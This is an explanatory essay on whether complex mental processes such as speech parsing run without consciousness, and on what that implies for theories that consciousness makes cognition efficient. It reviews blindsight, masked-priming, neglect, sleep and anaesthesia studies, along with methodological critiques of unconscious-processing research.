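# Complex Unconscious Processing and the Claim That Consciousness Makes Cognition Efficient

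## What is puzzling about complex processes that run without consciousness?

Much of the brain's work goes on without the person experiencing it. Psychologists call this unconscious processing. When a listener hears "the dog that chased the cat ran off", her brain has to cut a continuous stream of sound into words, find a meaning for each, and work out that the dog ran off, although "cat" stands right next to "ran". She hears what the sentence means without experiencing any of these steps, and she cannot choose to hear it as mere noise. A process counts as complex when it combines several pieces of information, depends on context or takes several steps, and understanding a sentence does all three.

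Complex unconscious processing challenges the popular idea that consciousness exists because it makes cognition work better or more efficiently. In *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Dessalles and Zalla (1996) point out that people analyse a visual scene, pick words out of a complex acoustic signal and adjust their walk to uneven ground without being aware of how they do it. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they assign these jobs to modules, specialised mental systems that work on their own kind of input and whose inner steps the rest of the mind cannot inspect. Of a sensory module's work, only the output reaches experience. These jobs are not simple reflexes, since an earlier word can affect how a person recognises a later one. If so much can happen without awareness, they ask, "why are we not unconscious like robots?" They want to know what advantage experience added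 in evolution.

Dessalles and Zalla object that the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of consciousness does not help explain why some complex processes run unconsciously. Edelman explained conscious perception by a continual exchange of signals between maps in the brain, and held that consciousness is cognitively efficient and makes animals better adapted. The objection doesn't refute him, but any efficiency theory has to answer it. If experience makes hard cognitive tasks more efficient, then recognising speech, which is hard and which people do all day, seems like a task that should involve it. A defender can reply that experience helps only with certain tasks, but must then explain which ones, and why recognising speech is not among them. Dessalles and Zalla must explain this too, since they go on to argue that experience serves to label mental representations.

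### Experience and access

The puzzle depends on which of at least two meanings of "consciousness" a theorist has in mind. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) draws the standard distinction. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with feeling a pain or seeing red. Block doubts that anyone can define this without circularity, and points to examples instead. A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Speech is the least important of these three uses, because Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

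Block uses two cases to distinguish experience from access. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. A critic could say that she did not experience it until then. The second case, access without experience, is based on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field yet guess well about what is there, such as whether a line is vertical or horizontal. Real patients guess only when an experimenter prompts them and offers a few options. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that he spontaneously knows there is an X on his blind side without any visual experience of it. Block does not claim that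 any such person exists.

The listener's parsing of her sentence is unconscious in both senses, and the meaning she hears is conscious in both, so the everyday case cannot settle whether experience or access makes the difference. Access is by definition the usability of information, and whether experience contributes to it is a further question. Block thinks people overlook this when they conclude that the function of experience is to make information usable, because blindsight patients do not put information from the blind field to rational use. The same mistake is easy to make with efficiency. If making a content available to planning and memory saves time, the saving should be attributed to availability until someone shows that experience had a part in it. It may also be impossible to separate the two contributions, since, as Fitch, Allen and Roskies point out in *The Evolutionary Functions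 of Consciousness*, the distinction is a conceptual one, and experience and access may be two aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

### Four uses of the word "unconscious"

Researchers apply "unconscious" to an operation, to a stimulus, to a piece of knowledge and to a whole person.

In the sentence example, the operation is unconscious. The listener hears every word, but she cannot tell by introspection how she found the subject of "ran". Dessalles and Zalla's main examples are all of this kind.

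Most laboratory work deals with unconscious stimuli instead. In *Neuroscientific Evidence for Processing Without Awareness*, Mudrik and Deouell (2022) review studies of pictures, printed words and other stimuli that people could consciously perceive if the experimenter had not prevented it. They exclude computations that nobody has access to, such as those that keep the body's internal state steady.

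Knowledge is unconscious, or "implicit", when a person has learned something but cannot state it. Psychologists usually test for this by asking learners to state the rule, and count the learning as explicit if they can. Block describes a related effect in memory. People count the vowels in a string of words and afterwards cannot recall or recognise the words. But when asked to complete the stem "rea-" however they like, they write "reason" more often if it was in the string.

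Finally, "unconscious" can describe a whole person, such as someone who is asleep, in a coma or under an anaesthetic. In *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, LeDoux (2025) calls being alive, awake and responsive "creature consciousness", and separates it from awareness of one's mental states. People have experiences when they dream, even though they are asleep, and a person who is awake does not experience many of the processes going on in her.

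Evidence about processes we don't experience need not apply to the processing of stimuli we don't perceive. Everyone parses spoken sentences without experiencing the parsing, but this doesn't show that the brain would parse a written sentence the reader never saw, and Mudrik and Deouell found no robust neural evidence that it does. If the brain failed to parse unseen sentences, that wouldn't show that parsing depends on experience either. Experimenters generally have to weaken a stimulus to hide it, and the brain may fail because the signal is weak.

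Anaesthesia raises different problems. *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* (Baylor College of Medicine, May 2026) describes recordings from hundreds of single neurons in the hippocampus, a structure associated with memory, in patients under general anaesthesia for epilepsy surgery. Scientific American reports that there were seven patients. While short stories played, the neurons' firing patterns differed between nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the researchers could use the patterns to predict upcoming words. The patients received a clear stimulus while their brains were in an abnormal state, which is almost the reverse of an experiment with hidden words, where a volunteer whose brain is working normally receives a faint stimulus. The Baylor researchers caution that their result may not extend even to sleep or coma, since they studied one type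 of anaesthesia and one region of the brain.

It is also hard to be sure that an anaesthetised patient experiences nothing. The 2026 review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* concludes that neither a lack of movement nor a lack of later recall shows that a patient experienced nothing. Another review from the same year, *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, distinguishes unconsciousness from "disconnected consciousness", in which a patient dreams while cut off from her surroundings. Mudrik and Deouell left out most studies of sleep and coma because of this difficulty.

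### Efficient in what?

A claim about efficiency needs to name the resource being saved. One process is more cognitively efficient than another if it does the same job with less time, less energy, fewer neural units (cells or groups of cells), less attention or fewer learning trials. Fitch and colleagues require that the functional aspects of consciousness work better, in the long run, than unconscious variants of the same type of processing, so comparing conscious chess with unconscious balance would not show whether consciousness makes cognition more efficient.

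A process can easily be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Suppose a brain has to distinguish objects that can have any of ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions of motion. It could use 1,000 units, one for each combination, or 30 units, one for each colour, each shape and each direction.

| Scheme | Units needed | Units active for one object |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per combination | 1,000 | 1 |
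| One unit per feature | 30 | 3 |

The feature scheme uses 970 fewer units but triples the activity. Which scheme uses less energy depends on how much energy a neuron needs to fire and how much it needs when silent. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin estimated that the electrical pulses neurons fire take 47% of the energy, the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells take 34%, and the resting state takes 13%, so silent cells still use a little energy. They predicted that the brain would use distributed codes, in which several cells together stand for one item and no more than about 15% of cells are active at once. Such codes save energy and let a fixed number of neurons do more computing. Dessalles and Zalla also object to dedicated units because the number of units is limited, while the possible combinations are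 practically endless.

The feature scheme has another drawback, which is not in the table. Suppose a red square moving left and a blue circle moving right appear together. Six units become active, but their activity alone is not enough to determine whether the square is red or blue. The brain also has to match each colour to the right shape, which researchers call binding, and this may take extra time or attention.

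A practised reader takes in a word at a glance, while people with alexia, a reading disorder, work words out at perhaps a second per letter, as Block notes. Reading at a glance takes much less time and attention, but learning to do it takes many trials over years of practice.

### What a trait does and what it evolved for

Even if consciousness were proven to make cognition more efficient, that would not settle why it exists. Fitch and colleagues distinguish a trait's current causal role from its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. The two can differ, as they do for feathers. Dinosaurs had feathers before powered flight evolved, so feathers cannot have originally been for flight. Ostriches descend from birds that flew, but their wing feathers may now serve for display or for controlling body temperature. A trait can also exist without selection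 having favoured it. Dessalles and Zalla give the example of the human chin, which appeared because the face and jaw got smaller.

If psychologists showed that people learn some task in fewer trials when they are conscious of it, they would have found a present effect of consciousness, or of whatever accompanies it. They would need more evidence to show that ancestors who had experiences left more offspring because they learned in fewer trials. And if experience is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies a neural process without affecting what happens next, then the neural process alone reduces the number of trials.

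### How experimenters check that nobody saw the stimulus

Experimenters can hide a stimulus in several ways. In masking, they show it very briefly, with a pattern immediately after it and sometimes also before it, so that people see only the pattern. In continuous flash suppression, they show one eye a still picture and the other eye rapidly changing patterns. The patterns dominate what people see and can keep the picture invisible for much longer than masking can.

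Experimenters then have to check that participants did not see the hidden stimulus. Subjective measures rely on what people say they saw. A common one is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear". The weakness of such reports is that people differ in how much they need to see before they will say they saw something. When a cautious participant denies seeing something she faintly saw, the experimenter wrongly attributes its effect to unconscious processing. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) discusses this "criterion problem" at length.

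Objective measures make people choose: was the line tilted left or right, was anything there or not? If they do no better than chance, the experimenter concludes that they did not consciously perceive the stimulus. The usual statistic is d′ ("d-prime"). If H is the proportion of stimulus trials on which a person answers "present", and F the proportion of empty trials on which she gives the same answer, then

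d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. When H equals F, d′ is zero, and the stimulus has made no difference to her answers. The point of the formula is to separate sensitivity from caution. Someone who answers "present" on 69% of stimulus trials and 31% of empty ones has a d′ of about 1. So does someone who answers "present" on 50% and 16%, though she reports the stimulus much less often.

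Objective measures can also mislead, depending on the question asked. Suppose an experimenter flashes a hidden digit, and it affects how fast people judge whether a second, visible digit is larger or smaller than five. Stockart and colleagues recommend asking whether the hidden digit was larger or smaller than five. If the experimenter asks a harder question, people may fail even though they consciously saw enough to produce the effect. If experimenters insist on chance performance, however, they may suppress the stimulus so strongly that too little signal remains to have any effect.

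In *Studying unconscious processing*, most of the 32 researchers favour using both subjective and objective measures. The two sometimes conflict, as in blindsight, where people deny seeing anything but still guess better than chance. They may have a faint experience that they are too cautious to report, or unconscious processing may guide their guesses. Stockart and colleagues accept that there is currently no definitive way to decide. They advise experimenters to call such a stimulus "subjectively invisible" and to state the theory behind their interpretation. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes the improved methods but expects deep disagreement to continue even if every laboratory adopts them, because researchers would still differ on the theoretical foundations.

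## Which complex processes have been shown to run unconsciously?

The evidence comes from people with brain damage, healthy people shown hidden stimuli, and people who are asleep or under anaesthesia. Convincing evidence has to show both that the brain did something complex and that the person did not experience it. Several famous experiments show one of these much better than the other.

### Brain damage

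Blindsight is the best-known case. A patient known as TN walked with a stick and reported seeing nothing after two strokes destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues asked him to walk without his stick down a corridor strewn with boxes and other objects, and he walked round all of them. His brain had to locate several objects, relate them to his own body and keep adjusting his path, which is much more complex than guessing whether a line is vertical or horizontal.

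The walk is good evidence that TN's brain used visual information. The evidence that he had no visual experience is weaker, because it rests mainly on his own report. Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. On his view, patients experience something in the blind field, but it is so unlike normal sight that they hesitate to call it seeing and answer "no" when an experimenter asks. Some patients do mention a vague sense that something moved.

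The main evidence against Phillips concerns d′, a measure of sensitivity that is supposed to stay the same however cautious a person is. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested GY, a patient with blindsight. He was more sensitive when choosing which of two intervals contained a stimulus than when saying whether a stimulus was present. A steady reluctance to say "yes" would not produce that gap. Phillips replies that a patient's caution may vary from trial to trial, which would lower the measured d′ on a yes-or-no task. The dispute is still open, and if Phillips is right, blindsight is not a case of unconscious perception.

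Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged areas of patient D.F.'s visual cortex that help to recognise shapes, but she still consciously sees colours and textures. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot set at different angles. She could not say which way it was tilted, or hold up a card at the matching angle. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it the right way as she reached. She also opened her finger and thumb to suit the width of blocks that she could not tell apart by looking. Milner and Goodale concluded that a pathway through the upper part of the brain guides the hand, and that a separate, lower pathway produces the shapes people experience.

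D.F. is conscious of the slot, but she does not experience its angle or the operation that turns the angle into a movement of her wrist. Critics have questioned how much of her skill is visual. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that her grip stopped matching the width of an object when she could no longer touch it at the end of the reach, so she may have been relying partly on touch. Defenders of the original account answer that touch comes too late to tell her how far to open her fingers on any one trial, though it may help her calibrate her grip.

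Brain imaging in healthy people gives the two-pathway account mixed support. Mudrik and Deouell describe an experiment in which hidden pictures of tools activated the upper pathway but not the lower one. In other experiments, activity in both pathways depended heavily on whether people saw the tools. In one of these, researchers could detect hidden tools from activity in all four lobes of the brain.

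The most striking claim about complexity comes from unilateral neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on their left even though their basic vision works. It usually follows damage to the right side of the brain. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a patient with neglect two line drawings of a house, one with smoke coming out of a window on the left. She could not detect the fire, but she said she would prefer to live in the house that was not burning. It looked as though her brain had recognised a fire, judged it dangerous and made only the resulting preference conscious. Mudrik and Deouell report that other researchers' attempts to repeat the result succeeded with some patients and some drawings but not with others. She may also have preferred that house without recognising a fire in the other, since a drawing with extra lines down one side might simply look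 less appealing.

Less famous experiments on neglect are more convincing. In 1993 McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues showed patients a picture on one side and then asked whether a string of letters was a word. A picture of a baseball bat on the neglected side made patients quicker to recognize "ball" as a word, and pictures on the neglected side helped as much as pictures on the other side. In 2000 Deouell and Soroker played two different spoken syllables at once, one on each side. The patients were aware only of a sound on the right, yet they named the syllable on the left better than chance. These experiments use clear, strong stimuli, but most involve one patient or a handful, and few measure awareness strictly.

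### Hidden numbers, words and signals

In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested how far the brain processes a number that people don't consciously see. Volunteers pressed a key with one hand if a visible number between 1 and 9 was larger than 5, and with the other hand if it was smaller. Just before that number appeared, another flashed for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, which masked it. The two numbers sometimes required the same hand (a 9 before a 6) and sometimes different hands (a 1 before a 6). People responded a few hundredths of a second faster when both numbers required the same hand.

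The experimenters also recorded electrical activity over the left and right motor cortex. Each side becomes more active as the hand it controls prepares to move. The hidden number briefly activated the side controlling the hand assigned to that number, even when the visible number called for the other hand. The result was the same whether the hidden number was a digit or a written word. The brain seemed to have read the number, compared it with five, applied the instruction and begun to prepare a hand without the volunteer consciously seeing the number.

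In 2001 Markus Damian proposed a simpler explanation. Each volunteer saw the same few numbers repeatedly and consciously pressed the same key every time a given number appeared. This might have linked the shape "9" directly to the right hand, so that a hidden 9 could trigger that hand without any comparison with five. In Damian's own experiments, people judged the size of objects from their names. Hidden words had an effect only if people had already responded to the same words when they were visible.

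Lionel Naccache and Dehaene answered in the same year by showing that hidden numbers affected responses even when those numbers had never appeared visibly. Mudrik and Deouell note that later experiments with words also found activity in motor areas when people had no chance to learn a link between a word and a key. Damian's explanation therefore can't account for all the results. But Wilfried Kunde and colleagues suggested in 2003 that people who expect numbers from 1 to 9 may prepare a response to every number in that range before the experiment starts. If so, people do the complex part consciously and in advance, and the hidden number only triggers the prepared response.

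Research on hidden words must also establish how deep the processing goes. Words hidden by masking activate the visual word form area, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that is active in reading, but this region could respond to familiar letter strings without processing their meaning. To rule out an effect of shared characters, Nakamura and colleagues used kanji and kana, two Japanese scripts that have none in common. They relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when an item is repeated. A hidden word in one script reduced the response to the same word in the other script in the left middle temporal gyrus, a region on the side of the brain involved in language. They later found a similar effect between Japanese and English, and weakened it by disrupting this region with magnetic pulses.

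The brain can therefore identify a hidden word as well as its letters. It is less clear whether it also processes the word's meaning. In 2019 Sheikh and colleagues trained a computer program to distinguish hidden animal names from other hidden words by the brain activity they produced. The program worked on Spanish words, but when trained on Spanish it failed on Basque ones. If the brain had represented the idea of an animal, the language should have mattered less. Mudrik and Deouell conclude that unconscious processing clearly extends to spelling and word identity, and "possibly" to meaning.

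Researchers have a similar difficulty with hidden pictures. When Stein and colleagues showed people masked faces and houses in 2021, activity in areas of the visual cortex that respond to particular categories still differed between the two, even when people guessed no better than chance. But under that strict test, the category information was no clearer in the specialised face and place areas than in earlier visual areas, so the brain may have registered only that faces and houses have different outlines. The information became clearer in the specialised areas only when the researchers relied on a subjective measure.

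Combining words is a better test of complexity than recognising them, because a sentence means more than a list of its words. In 2014, Van Gaal and colleagues tested whether the brain combines hidden words, using pairs such as "not bad" followed by a noun such as "murder". They measured the N400, an electrical brain response that grows when a word is harder to interpret in its context. If the brain combined "not" and "bad" into something positive, "murder" should produce a larger N400 than if it registered only "bad". They found this larger N400, but the volunteers' behaviour showed no such effect.

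In 2019 Mongelli and colleagues used hidden words and short hidden sentences, each followed by a picture that did or did not match. A hidden single word changed the N400 to the picture, but a sentence did so only when people could see it. The experiment did not exactly repeat van Gaal's, and a two-word phrase is easier to combine than a sentence, so both results could be right. Still, a single positive result with no effect on behaviour is weak evidence that people understand hidden phrases.

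Van Gaal and colleagues have better evidence that hidden signals can trigger control over action. In experiments published from 2008 onwards, they told volunteers to press a key as soon as they saw one symbol, but to hold back if a different symbol came just before it. On some trials, masking hid the stop symbol. Volunteers then tended to press the key anyway, but more slowly, and activity changed in frontal regions that people use when they stop themselves deliberately. Many psychologists had thought that only conscious processing could produce this sort of control. But the volunteers had consciously learned what the stop symbol meant and were ready for it on every trial, so the objection about prepared responses applies too.

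### Sorting words while asleep

Kouider and colleagues had people sort clearly audible spoken words while falling asleep. They pressed a key with one hand for animal names and with the other for anything else. They stopped pressing as they drifted off, but in the early stages of sleep, activity over the motor cortex continued to favour the correct hand. Sorting the words this way seems to require some grasp of what they mean.

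As with the masked numbers, the volunteers set up the task while they were awake. They may also have had some experience of the words, since the boundary between drowsiness and light sleep is not sharp. Other research suggests that sleep reduces language processing, especially at its higher levels. In *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep*, Wilf, Ramot and colleagues (2016) scanned ten people, both awake and in non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep, as they heard scrambled sounds, sentences made of meaningless words and ordinary sentences. Sleep weakened brain responses more at the higher levels. Makov and colleagues (2017) found that the sleeping brain tracked syllables but not the larger units made up of them.

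### Stories played to anaesthetised patients

*Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint that gave the first account of the recordings Baylor College of Medicine announced in May 2026. *Nature* published a much revised version in 2026. The team recorded from a part of the hippocampus that surgeons were about to remove. They paused the operation for about half an hour, inserted a thin probe with several hundred recording sites, and played sounds in the operating room. According to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*, the main anaesthetic was propofol, and the patients reported no memory of the sounds afterwards.

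Three patients heard mostly identical tones, but one in five was an "oddball" of a different pitch. For two of the patients, the team swapped the common and rare tones halfway through 300 trials to distinguish a neuron's response to rarity from a preference for a particular pitch. The probes picked up 172 "units", each a single neuron or a small cluster that the probe could not separate. About 71% of the units changed their firing after a tone.

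The response to rarity itself was weak. The team trained a classifier, a computer program that guessed from the activity of the units what the patient had just heard. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), it could tell the two tones apart about 65% of the time, where chance was 50%, but it could tell rare tones from common ones at most 53% of the time. In one of the two patients, its performance on rare tones over the whole session was no better than chance. Accuracy was somewhat higher, at up to 62%, with slower electrical signals from the same probes.

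Performance on the rare tones improved over the ten minutes of the experiment, and the team called this learning in the preprint. Two referees objected that the depth of anaesthesia could have drifted, or that the neurons could have adapted to the repeated tone, which happens in many brain areas without learning. The team had no access to the records that would show whether the depth changed, though they argue that it was stable so long after the start of the operation. They replaced "learning" in the title with "plasticity", a broader word for change in the brain's responses. They also trained a small simulated neural network only to tell the two tones apart, and it too came to respond differently to rare tones. A response to rarity may therefore be a by-product of quite simple circuitry. Other researchers had already recorded such responses in anaesthetised animals and in people in a coma.

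In the story experiment, the patients heard 10 to 20 minutes of a storytelling podcast. Katlowitz and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers that places words with related meanings near each other, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 1.8) than to "pen" (2.5). They then tested whether these numbers could predict how much a unit would fire. Across all words, the average correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.46, partly because words were repeated, and a unit that always fires in the same way to the sound of "the" is easy to predict. When the team used each word only once, the average correlation fell to 0.17, so the predictions accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in firing. They were still better than chance in 84% of the units.

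A classifier also sorted single words correctly by kind of meaning about 60% of the time and by part of speech about 57% of the time, where chance was again 50%. More than 80% of individual units in each patient responded differently to nouns than to other words, but only about 5% distinguished verbs in this way.

These figures come from the two patients in the preprint. After one referee complained that so few patients could not support so strong a conclusion, the team added two more, and compared all four with ten people who heard the same podcasts awake while doctors monitored their epilepsy. Three people took part in both conditions. Part of the comparison concerns surprise, meaning how improbable a word is after the words before it, which the team calculated with the language model GPT-2. The *Peer Review File* gives these results:

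| | Anaesthetised | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4 | 10 |
| Units | 375 | 356 |
| Average correlation between firing and surprise | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Units whose firing varied with surprise (p < 0.05) | 66% | 69% |
| Units whose firing varied with how common a word is (p < 0.01) | 98% | 87% |

The measurements from the two groups are remarkably similar, although the team used a different type of electrode in the awake patients. The team takes the similarity to confirm that the anaesthetised hippocampus processes language much as it does in waking life. It could also mean that these measurements do not capture what following a story involves, since an awake patient follows the story and an anaesthetised patient presumably does not.

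*Nature* corrected the published article in June 2026 and again in an *Author Correction* (2026) dated 1 September. The preprint and the referees' file predate these corrections, so their figures may differ from those in the corrected article.

#### Do the neurons predict the next word?

Sameer Sheth, one of the senior authors, told Scientific American that the neurons were predicting the next word. The evidence is that activity during one word carries information about the meaning of the words after it. One referee pointed out that this could happen without prediction. In a story about a dog, words such as "barked" and "lead" are likely to appear near "dog", so the activity of neurons that respond only to "dog" will still be statistically related to the meaning of those words. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues show in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset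 brain encoding* that relations between neighbouring words can produce this pattern, and that the usual corrections do not remove it.

Katlowitz and colleagues partly accepted the point. They added a sentence to the article saying that the results do not necessarily imply active prediction, but they kept the word "prediction" in the abstract. The response to surprise is better evidence, because it depends on how well a word fits what came before. Rarity alone does not explain it, because units fired less for rare words in general but more for surprising ones. However, the response to surprise is very small on average.

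#### Did the patients' brains understand the stories?

Baylor College of Medicine says the findings suggest that language comprehension does not require consciousness. That claim is stronger than the recordings support. A classifier that can tell nouns from other words by the activity of neurons shows that the activity differs between them, but not what the difference represents. One referee imagined that nouns might tend to come before longer pauses than verbs do, in which case neurons that respond to pauses would appear to recognise nouns. The team ruled out some explanations of this type. The effect of word frequency remained when they compared only words of similar length, and the test with unrepeated words shows that the neurons' responses carry over from some words to others with related meanings.

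The classifier also doesn't show that the brain uses the information. Another referee noted that damage to the hippocampus on both sides does not usually cause a specific loss of language, so the hippocampus may receive the results of language processing without doing much of the processing itself. The authors reply that damage to Broca's area, which nearly everyone regards as a language area, often leaves no lasting loss of speech either. That weakens the argument from brain damage, but it doesn't show what the hippocampus does with nouns.

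In an earlier experiment with the same drug, propofol, Davis and colleagues (2007) tested whether sedated people still use the rest of a sentence to understand ambiguous words, such as "bark". They played sentences with and without such words to volunteers who were awake, lightly sedated or heavily sedated. Mudrik and Deouell report that language areas in the temporal lobe responded more to speech than to noise at every level of sedation. But these areas did not respond differently to ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, even under light sedation.

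The two studies do not contradict each other, because they measured different parts of the brain by different methods. Davis used brain scans, which might miss a change in a small number of neurons. The results also fit together if the anaesthetised brain retrieves information about single words but does little to combine them. To show comprehension, researchers would need evidence that an anaesthetised brain selects the right meaning of "bark", or that patients know something about the story later. Janna Helfrich, an anaesthesiologist at Yale who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that some patients recognise words from their operation better than chance without remembering that they heard them. Patients could remember words in this way without having understood a sentence.

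Finally, the patients may not all have been unconscious. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* describes a healthy volunteer who had stopped responding under the drug, but whose brain still showed the expected activity when an experimenter asked for particular mental images. Four other volunteers showed no such activity. Hidden consciousness seems unlikely in the surgical patients, who had been under anaesthesia for hours at a depth suitable for an operation, but nobody tested them for it.

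### Which cases are most secure?

No laboratory case is as secure as the everyday parsing of speech, but D.F.'s reaching comes close. She has described what she sees to researchers for decades, and the dispute about touch is about how her hand finds the right angle, not whether she consciously perceives that angle.

Masked words and numbers come next. Different laboratories using different methods have found that masked words affect the brain as words, and not only as shapes. It is still uncertain how much of the processing people did in advance and whether it involves meaning. Word priming in neglect patients supports the same conclusion, but with stronger stimuli and far fewer people.

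The hippocampal recordings are harder to rank because they support some claims better than others. They are fairly secure evidence that neurons carry information about individual words under propofol, although the data came from only four patients. They are much weaker evidence that the brain learned, predicted or understood anything. The evidence from Kouider's sleeping participants ranks slightly lower because it is less certain that they were unconscious.

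Blindsight ranks below all of these. TN's walk and GY's guesses are well documented, but Phillips disputes the claim that they involved no experience. The burning house and the hidden "not bad" come last. They would be the most complex processes on the list if real, but each depends on a result that later work has only partly supported or has failed to extend.

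## Where does unconscious processing fail?

The psychologist Ran Hassin argued in *Yes It Can* (2013) that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious ones can, such as reasoning and pursuing goals. He had two reasons to expect this before looking at any experiments. Conscious thought can handle only a few things at once, so a mind that depended on it for every important job would get little done. And on some accounts, the human form of consciousness evolved recently, so the basic functions may predate it.

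Neither reason is strong on its own. The limits of conscious thought show that unconscious reasoning would be useful, but not that anyone can do it. The argument from evolution depends on when consciousness appeared, which nobody knows. Hassin's principle is also more modest than it sounds. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a process computes and the steps it uses to do so. Hassin thinks that conscious and unconscious processes compute much the same things, but may differ in how they start and run. He could be right even if people did some jobs faster, or learned them in fewer trials, when conscious of them, because he denies only that consciousness is necessary for any of these jobs.

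In *Definitely maybe*, Hesselmann and Moors (2015) object that Hassin reviewed only the evidence that supported his view. For example, he cited his own finding that a single subtle exposure to the American flag moved people towards the Republican party for up to eight months. When many laboratories repeated the experiment together, they found no such effect. Hesselmann and Moors also complain that social psychologists often assume that people are unaware instead of testing it, and that they have changed what "unconscious" means. People in the flag experiment could see the flag, so at most they were unaware of its influence.

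Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a commentary on *Definitely maybe*, accept some of this criticism but defend the broader meaning. They argue that what the brain can do with unseen stimuli may be a small part of what it can do without awareness, and compare studying only hidden stimuli to studying memory only by having people memorise lists. This is a fair point, and on the broader meaning the everyday parsing of speech supports Hassin's claim. But the claim covers every function, and the experiments that seemed to support it for reading, arithmetic and complex decisions have not held up well.

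### Hidden sums and distracted car buyers

Reading and arithmetic seem to need conscious effort, so they are a hard test of Hassin's principle. In 2012 Asael Sklar, Hassin and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide problems such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for up to two seconds. People then named a visible number, and were slightly faster when it was the answer to the hidden problem. The effect appeared for subtraction, but for addition it appeared only with shorter problems and a different task.

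Researchers tested reading by measuring how long a phrase hidden by flashing patterns took to become visible. Nonsensical phrases, such as "I ironed coffee", became visible sooner than sensible ones. This suggested that the brain had combined the words before the person could see them.

Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data in 2018 and still found some evidence, though generally weak, that hidden sums had an effect. The data did not support the claimed difference between subtraction and addition. The reading result held up less well. In the same year, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues reported ten experiments with good statistical power in which they found no evidence that people understood hidden phrases or even single hidden words. The length of a phrase and the familiarity of its alphabet did affect the results, so the method could detect simpler processing.

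Heyman and Moors (2014), in *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently from Infrequent or Nonexistent Words*, had already found that real words became visible no sooner than made-up ones. With the same set-up, they did replicate the well-known finding that upright faces become visible sooner than upside-down ones. If the brain doesn't distinguish a hidden word from a non-word under these conditions, it is unlikely to detect that a hidden phrase such as "ironing coffee" makes no sense.

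Claims about "unconscious thought" concern unconscious operations rather than unseen stimuli. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had people read descriptions of four cars. In the harder version, each car had 12 features, and the best car had nine good ones. Some people then thought about the choice for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. About 60% of the distracted people chose the best car, compared with roughly a quarter of those who had deliberated. Dijksterhuis concluded that the distracted people had weighed the features unconsciously, and better than conscious thinkers, who can consider only a few at a time. If so, complex decisions would be a bad example of a task that consciousness makes more efficient.

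Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people in 2015, under the conditions earlier researchers considered best for producing the effect. Distracted people chose no better than people who deliberated. When Nieuwenstein's team pooled the earlier experiments, only the small ones had shown an advantage for distraction. Small experiments often produce large differences by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those experiments than small ones with no effect.

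Even a successful replication would not have shown that anyone had thought unconsciously. People could have consciously formed an overall impression of each car as they read about it, and then spoiled that impression by deliberating too long.

### How experimenters can find unconscious processing that isn't there

After the main task, Sklar's team tested how well each person could identify the hidden stimuli, and they analysed only the people whose results suggested they had not seen the sums. This method is common, and Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, finds versions of it as far back as 1884. He argues that it can produce false evidence of unconscious processing.

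Suppose that 100 people can all see the hidden stimuli slightly, well enough to get 55% of two-choice questions right in the long run. Each of them answers 40 questions. On average they get 22 right, but some are unlucky. The probability that a person gets 20 or fewer right is

P(X ≤ 20) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.32,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 20, and C(40, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right out of 40. About 32 of the 100 people therefore score 50% or less, and the experimenter classes them as unaware. On average these 32 people score about 46%, although they see the stimuli just as well as everyone else. If they took the test again, they would average 55%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People whom a researcher picks for an extreme score on an imperfect test tend to score closer to the average next time.

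The experimenter then finds that the hidden stimuli affected these 32 people and wrongly concludes that the effect was unconscious. With a longer test of 400 questions, only two or three people in 100 would fall into the wrong group, but few volunteers would want to take it.

Shanks simulated 200 people in whom the same knowledge determined both their awareness score and how much faster they responded. None of them had any separate unconscious knowledge. He then kept only those with an awareness score of zero or less. They still responded 64 milliseconds faster on average, compared with 101 milliseconds for the whole group. The general formula is

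z(X) = r × z(Y).

Here z(Y) is how far the selected people's awareness score lies from the group average, z(X) is how far their performance is expected to lie from the group's average performance, and r is the correlation between the two scores. Both distances are in standard deviations. A less reliable awareness test gives a lower r, so the "unaware" people perform more like everyone else. If the experimenter assessed awareness by tossing a coin, r would be zero and the "unaware" group would show the full effect.

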